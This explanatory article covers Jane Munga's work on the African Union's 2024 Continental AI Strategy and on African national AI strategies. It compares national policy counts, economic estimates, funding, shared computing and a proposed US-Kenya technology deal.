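# Jane Munga on the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and national AI strategies

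## Jane Munga and the African Union's AI strategy of 2024

Jane Munga is a fellow in the Africa Program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. She studies how African governments make policy on digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). She often writes about the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy of the African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 African states, and about the AI strategies or policies of individual governments. AU ministers endorsed the continental strategy in July 2024, and Munga treats it as the common reference point for the national ones.

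Before moving into research, Jane Munga advised the office of Kenya's Cabinet Secretary for information and communication technology, according to Just Security's contributor profile, *Jane Munga*. Her government work covered both national and regional digital policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Jane Munga* page. She holds a doctorate in political science from the University of Alabama. At Carnegie she leads the Africa Technology Policy Tracker (AfTech), a database of African digital laws, policies and regulations. It held 1,034 entries at its relaunch in April 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Africa Program Newsletter* (2026). She also sits on an international advisory body on the resilience of submarine cables and was a senior adviser to the 2025 and 2026 International AI Safety Reports, in which international experts review the capabilities and risks of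 general-purpose AI.

### From Sharm El Sheikh to Accra

The AU strategy began with an Egyptian proposal. At a meeting of Africa's communication and technology ministers in Sharm El Sheikh in October 2019, Egypt's minister, Amr Talaat, called for an expert working group to develop a common African approach to AI, according to the African Union's report of the meeting. In the African Union's *2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration* (2019), the ministers asked member states to form a group that would study a common stance on AI, a continent-wide framework for building skills, and a think tank to recommend joint projects. The group first met in Cairo that December. Its members compared what Ethiopia, Cameroon, Uganda, Algeria and Egypt were doing and discussed drafting an African strategy, according to DataGuidance's *African Bodies*.

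Nearly four years later, in November 2023, the ministers approved a "conceptual framework" in Addis Ababa setting out the strategy's key elements, according to the history in the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). In February 2024 the AU's Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, endorsed the framework and told the AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, to speed up work on a full strategy. The Commission held online consultations in April on AI's benefits, its risks and ethics, African capabilities, and cooperation. With technical and financial support from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, it had the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) ready for validation by May. More than 130 ministers and experts met online from 11 to 13 June, and the ministers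 endorsed the text unanimously, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). The Executive Council endorsed it in Accra, Ghana, on 18–19 July.

### Contents and requests

Agenda 2063 is the AU's long-term plan for the continent, ending a century after the founding of the AU's predecessor, the Organisation of African Unity. It has seven aspirations: inclusive growth, continental integration, good governance and human rights, peace, a strong cultural identity, development driven by Africa's own people, and influence in the world. In its AI strategy, the AU describes how AI relates to each one. For example, it lists AI that respects African languages, folklore and film under culture, and AI-driven warfare and disinformation under peace.

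The strategy's foreword and summary list five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment, and fostering cooperation. The body of the text adds a sixth, "an inclusive governance and regulatory framework". The difference may only reflect quick drafting, but it leaves unclear whether the AU regards governance as an aim in itself or as a means to the other five, and commentators have since read the strategy both ways.

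Below the focus areas come fifteen action areas, which the AU numbers in a single run. They are easier to remember by purpose:

| Purpose | Action areas, with the AU's numbers |
|---|---|
| Setting rules | Governance and regulation (1); ethical principles (10); technical standards for safety and security (11) |
| Putting AI to use | Public services (2); priority sectors such as agriculture, health and education (3); private companies (4); start-ups (5) |
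| Building the inputs | Datasets and computing (6); information integrity and media literacy (7); skills and talent (8); research and innovation (9) |
| Finding money and allies | Public and private investment (12); cooperation within Africa (13); a part in global AI governance (14); partnerships with the rest of the world (15) |

Agriculture, health and education are the AU's top three sectors for AI adoption. In farming, the AU points to small tools already in use that diagnose crop diseases or predict the price of produce, and it proposes centres of excellence to collect such examples so that other countries can copy them. When it discusses the inputs AI needs, it mostly describes shortages. Internet use on the continent doubled between 2015 and 2023, but only to 40 per cent. Training data in African languages and high-performance computers are scarce, and specialists are hard to keep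 because employers everywhere want them. Munga usually calls these inputs "enablers", and much of her later work on national strategies is about them.

The AU also makes requests of four parties. The longest list is for its own Commission, which is to write a five-year implementation plan that accounts for inequalities between member states, sponsor African-led research on AI's risks, hold an annual conference on AI safety and security, find new ways to raise money, and take an inventory of the continent's AI research centres. The AU asks governments to write national AI strategies, declare AI a national priority, train specialists and keep them in Africa, back start-ups, and regulate in ways that can keep up with advanced systems.

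The AU asks companies to invest in AI alongside local innovators and to help build datasets, computing capacity and skills. It asks much the same of development partners (chiefly foreign governments and agencies that give aid), provided that their support follows Agenda 2063. This appeal to outsiders is unsurprising, since international partners are to provide 58 per cent of the $608 million AU budget for 2025 that the Executive Council approved at the Accra meeting, according to the African Union's *Decisions* (2024).

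### Soft law and hard law

These requests are not binding. Courts or regulators can enforce hard law, such as statutes and regulations, while soft law, such as strategies, policies and technical standards, offers non-binding guidance. Munga and Quansah (2025), in *Understanding Africa's AI Governance Landscape*, take this distinction from a World Bank report that also describes industry self-governance and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision. Their example of hard law is the European Union's AI Act. In Africa they find "significant evidence of AI soft law", mainly in national strategies and policies, complemented by data protection and cybersecurity laws.

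The AU strategy is soft law too. Under Rule 33 of the African Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council*, the Assembly, the AU's summit of heads of state, can issue regulations and directives, which bind governments and are backed by sanctions. It can also issue recommendations, declarations and resolutions, which "are not binding" and serve to guide. Rule 33 is about the Assembly, but the Executive Council endorsed the AI strategy in Accra, so the rule alone does not establish that the strategy is non-binding. The ministers' wording also suggests that it is. They "requested" member states to support the strategy's implementation and to promote it in international talks. They also stressed that the whole decision, which covered the reports of several technical committees, should have no financial, legal or structural implications for the Union.

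Rule 36 lets the Assembly impose sanctions on a state that fails, without good cause, to comply with the Union's "decisions and policies", which arguably include an AI strategy. But the Assembly would have to set a deadline for compliance, and the Accra decision contains few requirements that a government could be shown to have broken.

The AU can make binding rules for digital technology by writing a treaty. In 2014 it adopted the Malabo Convention, on data protection, electronic commerce and cybersecurity. The convention needed fifteen ratifications to come into force and got the fifteenth only in 2023, as Akana and King'ori point out in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data protection. They judge the convention's influence to be limited, since only fifteen of 55 states had ratified it. The AI strategy took five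 months from mandate to endorsement, which suggests that soft law is quicker to agree. Ministers could approve it quickly and unanimously partly because it committed their governments to so little.

It is harder to say whether such a document changes anything. Turobov (2025), in *Strategic paradox*, analysed 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 and found that most were broad digital policies or communiqués, a sign of non-binding mandates and fragmented coordination on AI. Turobov argues that this is partly deliberate, because the AU writes ambitious policy before the electricity, cables and institutions exist, in the hope that the policy will help bring them about. Turobov also warns that frameworks without enforcement "can collapse into confusion".

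### Munga's reading

Munga assesses the AU strategy in short papers, most directly in the one with Quansah, a research analyst at Carnegie. They describe the strategy as the "anchor AI document" for the continent because it gives all 55 member states a single vision. Their description gained support in April 2025, when 49 African countries, most of the AU's membership, endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Kigali. By Munga and Quansah's account, the declaration affirms the vision in the AU strategy. However, the declaration is soft law, like the strategy, and a government gives up little by signing it.

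Several governments published their national strategies before the AU published its continental one, so "anchor" should not be taken to mean that the national strategies grew out of it. Akana and King'ori found that many national documents, including older ones, shared principles with the AU's, such as the need for high-quality data and for ethical rules that respect human rights. The AU strategy can't have been the source of those principles in the older documents. Common influences such as UNESCO are a likelier explanation. UNESCO's member states agreed on a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and it later supported the drafting of the AU strategy. The AU text may well have been a model for governments that started later, but that would have to be shown country by country.

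Munga and Quansah also read the strategy as presenting AI as a means of social and economic development, tied to Agenda 2063 and especially to health, education and agriculture. The text supports this reading on almost every page. The estimates of the economic gain are much less reliable. The AU cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to the African economy, or 6 per cent of its GDP. But elsewhere the strategy puts the continent's combined GDP at about $3.4 trillion, and $1.5 trillion is 44 per cent of that. The AU also calculates that Africa would gain $110–220 billion a year if it captured 5 per cent of what the consultancy McKinsey expects from generative AI worldwide. Munga and Quansah give a range of $2.9 billion to $4.8 billion by 2030. Estimates this far apart are not much use for planning, and the AU concedes that evidence on AI's social and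 economic impact in Africa "is lacking". Specific uses that can be tested, such as the crop-disease tools, are a better argument for AI as a tool of development.

Akana and King'ori instead treat governance as the foundation of the strategy, essential to every focus area, and spend most of their analysis on data protection, oversight bodies and ethics. Munga and Quansah include governance among their enablers, but they see its purpose as helping Africans get social and economic benefits from AI. The AU's text supports either emphasis, since regulation is the first of its fifteen action areas but is not among its five headline aims.

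Munga and Quansah quote the AU's description of national strategies as an "important starting point" for governing AI, and add that AI-specific documents are "generally considered the most effective" for coordinating it. They do not say who considers them so, or on what evidence. In the AU's text, "important starting point" describes the third of five governance activities. The first, which the AU calls "a crucial first step", is to enact, apply and where necessary amend the laws that countries already have, including those on data protection, consumer rights and competition. The second is to look for gaps in those laws. Assessment tools and continuing research come after the national strategies. The order matters in practice because a country with a working data protection authority can act on AI without an AI strategy. Akana and King'ori report that authorities in Senegal and Morocco have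 already taken administrative action against facial recognition.

A data protection authority cannot decide which sectors to prioritize or who will pay for computing, so a government also needs its own plan. During the Kigali summit, Carnegie held a ministerial dialogue with Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and partners on digital policy. Participants wanted countries to align their plans with the AU strategy. Munga and Quansah report that they also warned against "copy-pasting" and wanted each country's policy to fit its own agenda and circumstances.

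## How African national strategies compared in 2024 and 2025

Munga compares national AI plans using AfTech, the Carnegie database she leads. Carnegie built it with the African Telecommunications Union, an intergovernmental body, and gathers documents partly through government-appointed contacts. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, describes the alternative as downloading files from several ministries' websites, then asking a colleague in Nairobi or Lagos for a law that can't be found online.

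Carnegie's staff classify each document by the part of the digital economy it concerns (infrastructure, platforms, skills or innovation), the type of instrument (policy or strategy, law, regulation), and whether a national government or the AU issued it. They also tag it by subject from a list of twenty-five that includes data centres, digital payments and consumer protection.

Munga (2024), in *The Africa Technology Policy Tracker*, gave the totals for December 2024, and Munga (2026), in *Africa’s Digital Infrastructure Imperative*, gave those for April 2026:

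| | December 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries covered, besides the AU | 35 | 54 |
| Policies and strategies | 217 | 252 |
| Laws | 170 | 323 |
| Regulations | 168 | 459 |
| All documents | 555 | 1,034 |

Carnegie's collection nearly doubled in sixteen months, but not all of the 479 added documents were newly written. Carnegie added nineteen countries, and the oldest document now dates from 1971 instead of 1988. Policies and strategies, the category that includes AI plans, grew by only 35 documents. Rwanda, Nigeria, the Gambia and Kenya supplied 240 of the 555 documents in the earlier collection, while at least one country had a single entry.

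The count of AI documents changed in the same way. In December 2024 Munga listed four for that year, three from the AU and one from Nigeria. In September 2025 Munga and Quansah listed six for 2024: the AU strategy and national documents from Ethiopia, Libya, Mauritania, Nigeria and Zambia. They mention white papers separately, which may be why the AU's number fell from three to one. Shehu and Onunwa report in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) that Ethiopia adopted its policy in June 2024 and Zambia launched its strategy that November. Both documents existed when Munga made the first count, but Carnegie had not yet recorded them. Any trend drawn from AfTech's most recent years is therefore provisional.

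The size of a country's entry is also a poor guide to the quality of its rules. A writer for ICTworks looked at the records for Nigeria, Rwanda and Zambia and concluded that "regulatory volume tells you almost nothing about regulatory quality". The writer also found that the label "cybersecurity" covered very different things from one document to the next. The Gambia had the third-largest entry in 2024, but the OECD case study *AI governance in Africa* does not list it among the African countries with a national AI strategy.

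### How many countries have a plan

By September 2025 Munga and Quansah had found fifteen national AI documents, of which twelve were strategies and three were policies. They found that governments used the two in much the same way, although in principle a strategy is a road map and a policy sets more specific principles and guidelines. They also counted two continental documents, the AU strategy and an AI blueprint from Smart Africa. In *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (June 2026), Munga put the number of countries with a published strategy or policy at sixteen.

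Other counts differ. The OECD names seventeen countries that had adopted a strategy by April 2026. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, counted at least eight shortly after Kenya launched its strategy in March 2025, with five more countries drafting. Even where two totals are close, their compilers can disagree about individual countries:

| Country | Munga and Quansah, September 2025 | Shehu and Onunwa, October 2025 | OECD, April 2026 |
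|---|---|---|---|
| Lesotho | Draft | Second draft | Both adopted (2025) and under development |
| Mauritania | Published in 2024 | Draft, not adopted | Adopted in 2024 |
| Namibia | Published in early 2025 | No strategy, only a readiness report | Not listed |
| Nigeria | Published in 2024 | Draft published in 2024 | Adopted in 2025 |

Most of the disagreement comes from the difference between publishing a plan and adopting it. A government can publish a draft and leave it unadopted for years, or launch a strategy without releasing the text, as Cameroon did in July 2025. Shehu and Onunwa describe Cameroon's strategy as unavailable on one page and as published on another. Some of the differences are probably mistakes. The OECD lists Zimbabwe twice, under 2023 and 2026, although Shehu and Onunwa could find only an advanced draft in October 2025.

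Although the totals differ by one or two, fewer than a third of the AU's 55 members have a national AI plan by either Munga's count or the OECD's. Findings about "African AI strategies" therefore describe a minority of governments, probably those more interested in AI.

### Shared sectors and enablers

The governments in Munga and Quansah's survey most often chose agriculture, government services and health as sectors for AI. The AU's top three are agriculture, health and education. The national governments chose government services more often than education, which is understandable, since a ministry can introduce AI in its own offices without persuading anyone else to use it.

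Munga and Quansah give three examples of how governments chose where to use AI. Kenya chose use cases that fitted its existing plans, Vision 2030 and the government's "Bottom-Up Economic Transformation Agenda". Egypt judged each use by feasibility (whether the technology is mature), desirability (its effect on society) and viability (the return on investment). Rwanda looked for sectors where AI could bring significant outcomes and benefits, a criterion that would exclude very little, at least as Munga and Quansah summarise it. Egypt's method is the easiest for outsiders to check, because they can later see whether the technology worked and whether the investment earned a return.

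The survey also compared enablers. Governance and talent were common to every country, followed by data, research and innovation, and digital infrastructure. Munga and Quansah add financing from government or public-private partnerships.

The Africa Declaration from the Kigali summit has a similar list, with commitments in seven areas: talent, data, infrastructure, market, investment, governance and institutional cooperation. It also announced a $60 billion fund and an Africa AI Council to promote AI initiatives, especially in governance. In June 2026 Munga compared the national strategies under the same seven headings, slightly reworded, and found that the strategies converged on all seven.

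That convergence is real but easy to overstate, because the headings are so broad that almost any government's AI plan would touch most of them. A Brazilian or Vietnamese strategy might fit them just as well. Two countries can both list "data" when one means opening government records to start-ups and the other means keeping citizens' data in the country. The survey is better evidence that African governments see the same shortages than that they agree on how to address them.

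### The $2.9 billion estimate

The unit in Munga and Quansah's estimate of the economic gain from AI, $2.9 billion to $4.8 billion by 2030, is almost certainly wrong. *AI for Africa* (2024), by the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, gives the lower figure as $2.9 trillion and attributes it only to "recent estimates". Yves Iradukunda, the top civil servant in Rwanda's technology ministry, also quoted $2.9 trillion at the Kigali summit, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AI to Drive $2.9 Trillion for Africa by 2030*. The origin of the upper figure, 4.8, is unclear.

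Another figure in the survey gives reason to doubt that its estimate of AI's value, at most $4.8 billion, is really in billions. Munga and Quansah report that Africa needs more than $7 billion to make up its shortages of data, computing and skills, which would be more than AI was worth. Estimates that really are in billions are also far higher. McKinsey's *Africa’s gen AI potential* puts the value of generative AI alone, used at scale, at $61 billion to $103 billion.

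Correcting "billion" to "trillion" does not make the estimate reliable. GSMA equates the $2.9 trillion with a 3 per cent increase in annual GDP, but 3 per cent of the $3.4 trillion economy in the AU strategy is about $100 billion, close to the top of McKinsey's range. The $2.9 trillion therefore can't be one year's gain at that rate, and would have to be a total over many years or the result of extra growth that compounds.

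Other forecasts vary widely too. The United Nations Development Programme cites a PwC estimate of about $1.2 trillion by 2030, according to Ecofin Agency's *AI Could Add $1.5 Trillion to Africa's GDP by 2030* (2024), while the AU cites PwC for $1.5 trillion. The African Development Bank estimates $1 trillion by 2035, as WeeTracker reports in *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025). Munga and Quansah use their figure only to introduce the subject, so the slip does not affect their counts or comparisons.

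### The ministerial dialogue in Kigali

A published strategy contains only the views a government kept during drafting. Munga and Quansah turn to the ministerial dialogue in Kigali for franker opinions. They quote the participants without naming them, so readers can tell what officials worried about but not which governments they represented.

Participants' main complaint was that Africa imports most of its AI. They said that foreign developers design these systems for other places and that much of the global discussion about AI has left Africa out. One speaker wanted AI built "with Africa, by Africa, and for Africa". Another suggested that the continent set its own goal, perhaps local models that serve African users better than imported ones while using less energy and less advanced computing. Several of these remarks concern what policymakers call sovereign AI, meaning models, data and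 computing that a country can build or control itself.

Participants reported shortages in all five enablers the survey identified. On talent, they noted that Africa has only 3 per cent of the world's AI specialists, despite its large, young population. Government representatives described Togo's plan to train 50,000 people in AI skills by 2025 and another 50,000 every year after that. Others pointed out that training alone could make matters worse, since people with new skills and no local employer tend to leave, which is a good reason not to measure success by the number of trainees.

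Participants were concerned that developers had not built today's large language models on African data, and that foreign companies own much of the data Africans produce. They blamed the lack of African data for much of the bias in AI systems and wanted local datasets in African languages. The OECD agrees that African languages are badly underrepresented in the training data of most commercial systems, which makes those systems less accurate in African settings. Ethiopia and Senegal both prioritise local languages in their strategies. Participants also asked governments to adopt the AU's data policy framework so that data can move between African countries. This would help small countries pool their data, but governments that treat data as a matter of sovereignty may be reluctant to share it, even with neighbours.

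A participant in Kigali described a Nigerian government project, with universities and companies, to build a language model in five local languages. Nigeria launched the model, N-ATLAS, later in 2025 with Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, according to Shehu and Onunwa; the OECD adds Nigerian-accented English. The model is a working product, though it covers fewer local languages than planned. Nigeria also works on good data and specialised models for fields such as farming and law, because training the largest models often costs too much. The OECD thinks most countries will need some such mixture, since neither buying everything abroad nor building everything at home looks viable.

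Participants hoped that aligning national policies with the AU strategy would avoid duplicated work, support the African free trade area and give the continent a stronger voice abroad. In practice, such alignment is hard to reconcile with their warning against "copy-pasting". By July 2025 Smart Africa was discussing a harmonised model for AI policies with African governments, and it planned to launch a template that November, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *What's Next for Africa's AI Future?* (2025). A template saves time for ministries with few specialists, but those ministries are also the most likely to copy it unchanged.

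Zambia wrote its strategy with technical assistance from the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation based in London, and contributions from Finland and an American aid programme. The Global Center on AI Governance asks whose priorities guide a strategy written with foreign help. It also credits Zambia with consulting widely and assessing the country's own needs first, so a strategy written with such help can still reflect national priorities.

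### From documents to results

Munga and Quansah conclude that African governments have made significant gains in "policy posture" but need to do more in "policy action". Their evidence, fifteen documents and a ministerial meeting, supports the first judgment better than the second. It can show direction and shared priorities, but establishing that action is weak requires looking for budgets, laws and working projects.

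Shehu and Onunwa tried to do that in October 2025. They scored countries out of 24 on twelve criteria, three in each of four groups:

- policy design: a finished strategy, specific aims and a responsible institution
- implementation: a budget, public participation and projects under way
- accountability: laws, ethics and monitoring
- external engagement: regional work, international work and foreign investment in AI

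Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest, with 20 points each, and Botswana scored lowest, with 3. Most of the countries near the bottom have no finished strategy, partly because finishing one earns points. Among higher-scoring countries, the link between having a finished strategy and scoring well is weak. South Africa scored 19 with only a draft, while Benin, which adopted a strategy in January 2023, scored 13. Benin's plan has 123 actions and an estimated cost of about $8.3 million, but most of the actions were still in planning.

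Funding differed just as much. Ethiopia gave its AI institute about $7.7 million from the federal budget in 2025, 42 per cent more than the year before. Kenya committed about $1.1 billion up to 2030, mainly for infrastructure. Senegal estimated that its strategy would cost about $46 million over five years. Nigeria's strategy had no budget lines, and outside partners supplied $3.5 million to start it. These sums are not directly comparable, because an annual appropriation is much firmer than an estimate of what a plan would cost. Shehu and Onunwa found few dedicated multi-year budgets and few systems for tracking progress. Egypt, however, has indicators tied to milestones after one, three and five years.

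The ranking is rough, and a gap of two or three points means little. Column Content, a company that Shehu heads, produced the study, according to Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*. Shehu and Onunwa say they assessed twenty countries but give scores for twenty-four, and they give Tanzania 10 points in one place and 13 in another. If the criteria carry equal weight, as a maximum of 24 suggests, external engagement accounts for a quarter of the total, and a government can earn part of that by hosting conferences.

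The general finding is better supported, because officials from twelve African countries described similar problems at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. According to the OECD, they reported that AI projects often lack stable funding and technical staff once a pilot ends, and that most countries are still setting up ways to coordinate ministries and monitor results.

The Global Center on AI Governance asks whether some governments wrote AI strategies too early. It argues that many of them are adding AI plans to older digital plans they never carried out. Zambia's strategy, for example, runs from 2024 to 2026, with targets for the first 100 days, the first year and the second year. Providing reliable electricity and rural internet access alone will take longer. The Global Center also worries that attention to AI crowds out other useful technologies. It would prefer governments to regulate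 AI's particular risks and include the technology in broader national development plans.

It does see advantages in a separate strategy, which can show investors that a government is serious and set priorities for spending. It praises Kenya for setting deadlines for some measures, such as AI hubs in special economic zones, whereas many strategies only vaguely promise to set up a fund.

AfTech's records are partial evidence against the charge that governments have neglected basic infrastructure. Infrastructure features in 90 per cent of the documents, and 57 per cent deal with nothing else. Munga infers that demands are accumulating, because governments must now provide for AI while they are still connecting people to the internet. But this also supports much of the Global Center's case, since decades of infrastructure policies did not close the older gaps. It is still disputed whether a separate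 AI strategy helps a government raise money for this infrastructure or distracts it from the work. Comparing spending and connection rates in countries with and without a strategy would begin to answer this, though the countries that write strategies may already be better organised.

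## Proposals in 2026 for carrying the strategies out

### The AU's timetable

In the last chapter of its strategy, the African Union divides implementation from 2025 to 2030 into two phases with a review between them. During the preparatory first phase, in 2025 and 2026, governments write national strategies and rules, while the AU raises money, trains officials, creates an advisory board and designates centres of excellence. The AU reviews progress in 2027 and starts the "core projects" in 2028, which leaves at most three years for them. This schedule is slow for a technology that changes every few months, although ministries without AI specialists could hardly begin with the projects.

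The chapter's only paragraph on financing includes no costs. The AU is more specific elsewhere in the strategy. It wants African governments and companies to provide most of the investment in African AI, so that the continent keeps sovereign capabilities, but it concedes that private African finance for AI is "insignificant". It plans a financing strategy, two forums on financing by 2030, and a regional fund for responsible AI that would draw on development funds, companies and philanthropists.

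The AU plans a readiness index, a web portal and a dashboard to monitor progress. Governments are to evaluate their own strategies and supply information on budgets, funding and targets. If they did, outsiders could compare spending across countries. But Shehu and Onunwa found that few governments had systems for tracking this information, which would leave many with little to report.

Most of the steps known to have followed are agreements. Future Media News (2025) reports that by April 2025 the AU was describing its support for member states as part of a five-year implementation plan. CIO Africa's *AUC Signs Partnership With Google To Advance Africa's AI & Digital Capacity* (2026) reports that the AU Commission and the United States agreed in January 2026 to set up a working group on investment, and that the Commission signed a memorandum with Google on AI and digital transformation in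 February. The index, portal and dashboard that the 2027 review will need are not among these steps.

Some national strategies are late too. Gabon was still finalising its plan for 2026–2030 at the end of November 2026, according to Whitehead's *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (2026), an article for the news site iAfrica. South Africa's redraft of its AI policy has been delayed until March 2027, after the first phase ends, according to Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026).

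Smart Africa, the alliance that co-hosted the Kigali dialogue, has a more visible body at work, the Africa AI Council. Smart Africa's board formally established the council in November 2025, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). MEA Tech Watch's *Zerrouki appointed member of Africa AI Council* (2026) reports that the council first met in January 2026. Its members met in person that March at a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona, according to Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (2026). The council is separate from the advisory board in the AU's plan, although the AU's infrastructure commissioner sits on Smart Africa's board.

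### Sharing computing power

Munga's papers from the first half of 2026 address what the AU's chapter leaves vague, chiefly who will supply the machines and the money. She wrote the earliest with Lakshmee Sharma, a Carnegie analyst of technology and international affairs, for the India AI Impact Summit in February. Sharma and Munga (2026) argue in *South-South AI Collaboration* that developing countries should cooperate more closely because few can afford AI's inputs alone. They want governments to build on existing national programmes, set up time-limited working groups with a practical task, and pool money for shared infrastructure.

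They are wary of simple copying because of how it turned out in farming. From the 1970s Brazil shared techniques from its Cerrado savannah with countries including Mozambique, Ghana and Senegal. Productivity rose in some regions, but the techniques also contributed to soil degradation and water stress. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia later adapted the methods to use less water.

Their main example in AI is the IndiaAI Mission, which gives Indian companies and researchers cheap access to about 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Private cloud companies compete in tenders to supply and run the chips. The government does not own them, but it decides who may use them and at what price. It pays up to 40 per cent of the bill for start-ups, researchers and universities, and the whole bill for start-ups that build foundation models, the general-purpose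 models on which other products are built. In return, the government takes a stake of about 2 to 4 per cent in the companies it helps.

This arrangement spares India the cost of buying and running data centres, but India still has to fund the subsidy. Sharma and Munga doubt that smaller or poorer states could do the same, because India has a bigger public budget, more engineers and a market large enough to bargain with suppliers. A country with a few dozen AI start-ups would probably attract few bids and pay more for each hour of computing. They think other countries can borrow the division of roles, in which the government pays for a say over who uses privately owned machines. Several African states could run such a scheme together.

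In South Africa's model, the government owns and funds the Centre for High Performance Computing, which also serves researchers and institutions elsewhere in the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc. Neighbouring countries can use a supercomputer without having to buy, house and replace one, but they depend on South Africa's government to keep paying for it, and their researchers could lose out when demand is high. The centre's users are universities, researchers and public-interest projects, so a start-up with a commercial product would gain more from the Indian model.

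Sharma and Munga also discuss data sharing for LatAm-GPT, a language model coordinated from Chile. More than thirty Latin American and Caribbean institutions contribute to it under licences that generally permit training but let contributors keep ownership. A similar licence could address the complaint in Kigali that foreign companies own much of the data Africans produce. Sharma and Munga concede that nobody yet knows how well such regional models will perform or whether they can cover their costs. InkubaLM, a small South African model for languages such as Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, needs far less computing power because its developers built it for specific tasks such as translation.

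Their working groups would have to produce something officials can use. For example, a group on computing would bring together IndiaAI, Brazil's public computing centres and southern African facilities to write shared guidance on procurement and access. Smart Africa has since adopted a similar format. On 1 December 2026, it and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective, which will hold sprints, each on one question, for the Africa AI Council's six working groups, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). The organisers have not said when the sprints will start or how they will choose participants.

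### New demands before old gaps close

Shared chips do little for people without internet access. Munga's April brief traces how the infrastructure policies that dominate AfTech's records built up over three decades. Between 1995 and 2005, governments' policies mainly covered basic access. Over the next decade they added cybersecurity, data protection, digital identity and payments, and since 2016 they have added data centres, cloud services and AI. The earlier tasks remained because governments had not finished them, a pattern Munga calls "sequential and cumulative demand".

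The figures on internet use support her. About 36 per cent of Africans are online, though more than 80 per cent live within reach of a broadband signal, so at least 44 per cent have a signal but are offline. Munga attributes this mainly to a lack of skills and the price of handsets and data. Cheaper phones might help these people, most of whom would not benefit from more towers.

The shortage of electricity is more basic. Munga's July 2026 article *Another Commission for Global AI Governance* cites a World Bank estimate that only 53 per cent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have electricity. She adds that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity and that only 5 per cent of its AI specialists can get the computing power they need. A lack of energy can also hold back data centres. In Kenya, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 announced a $1 billion investment that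 included a data centre. Munga says only that it "faces implementation challenges", but according to the Semafor report she cites, the cause is a shortage of energy.

AfTech's counts are weaker evidence than these figures. They record what governments wrote about. Munga's definition of infrastructure is also wide, covering radio spectrum as well as cables, which partly explains why 90 per cent of the documents fall under it. A minor telecoms regulation counts the same as a national broadband plan.

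Munga asks international bodies to keep connectivity at the centre of their agendas while they discuss AI, but she does not conclude that AI should wait. She wants investors to support several layers at once, from cables to digital services, and to plan around data rules from the start, since a data centre is a poor investment if the law requires its customers' data to be kept elsewhere. The Global Center on AI Governance is more doubtful that governments can do all this at the same time. The stalled project in Kenya suggests that at least electricity has to come first.

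### A technology deal with the United States

In June Munga proposed that Kenya and the United States, the largest foreign supplier, sign a Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum between the White House's science and technology office and a partner government. The United States had signed four, with the United Kingdom in September 2025, Japan and South Korea that October, and Sweden in May 2026. All four promote AI innovation, compatible rules and standards, and exports of the American "full stack", a package of chips, data centres, models and applications. Each also covers areas where the partner is strong, such as nuclear energy in the British deal and undersea cables in the Swedish one. Working groups from the two governments then set priorities and oversee the work, but the memorandum doesn't oblige either side to spend money.

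No African country has such a deal. Munga writes largely for policymakers in Washington, and much of her argument concerns China, which pledged $50 billion to Africa in 2024, partly for AI-related projects. She argues that if the United States delays, rival systems will become hard to displace. She chose Kenya because it has an AI strategy, long-standing ties with Washington and offices of Google, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco. Kenya's technology minister had also announced talks with the United States about AI cooperation at the India summit.

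Munga proposes seven areas for the deal and presents the Africa Declaration's seven priorities as a guide to what cooperation must address. The two lists overlap but do not match one to one:

| Africa Declaration's priority | Nearest area in Munga's proposed deal |
|---|---|
| Talent | Skills, research and innovation; visas, exchanges and flights |
| Data | None of its own |
| Computing and digital infrastructure | AI infrastructure |
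| Innovation and markets | Skills, research and innovation; commercial diplomacy |
| Investment | Financing; commercial diplomacy |
| Governance | Governance and regulatory alignment |
| Institutional coordination | Regional and multilateral strategy, in part |

Munga covers some data questions under other areas, such as secure hosting under governance and local-language models under infrastructure. The lack of a separate area for data is still odd, because the British, Japanese and South Korean deals all provide for new datasets, and data is a priority in Kenya's own strategy. The two governments could also easily disagree about data. Munga's framework would reduce rules that limit cross-border digital services, which would suit American companies, while officials in Kigali wanted more African control over data. Kenya's negotiators would have good reason to ask for an eighth area covering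 data.

Critics say these deals merely repackage sales that companies had already arranged. Munga accepts that this may be true in some markets, but replies that companies in Africa face fragmented regulation, scarce finance and high risk, and need governments' help with all three. Her argument is plausible, but it depends on American public lenders offering finance on terms Kenyans can afford. Munga names the price of American technology as a persistent obstacle and notes the criticism that Washington has been shrinking the agencies that would do this work.

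Unrelated disputes can also stop a deal. The United States paused its agreement with Britain during a wider trade dispute, and a health agreement with Zambia stalled over a link between health aid and critical minerals. Munga proposes keeping the technology deal separate from other disputes, convening its working group soon after signing, and having both governments name the agencies responsible for each area. These steps would protect a deal from neglect but would do much less against a government that wanted to use it as leverage. Kenya would probably struggle to keep its agreement out of a trade dispute, since Britain could not.

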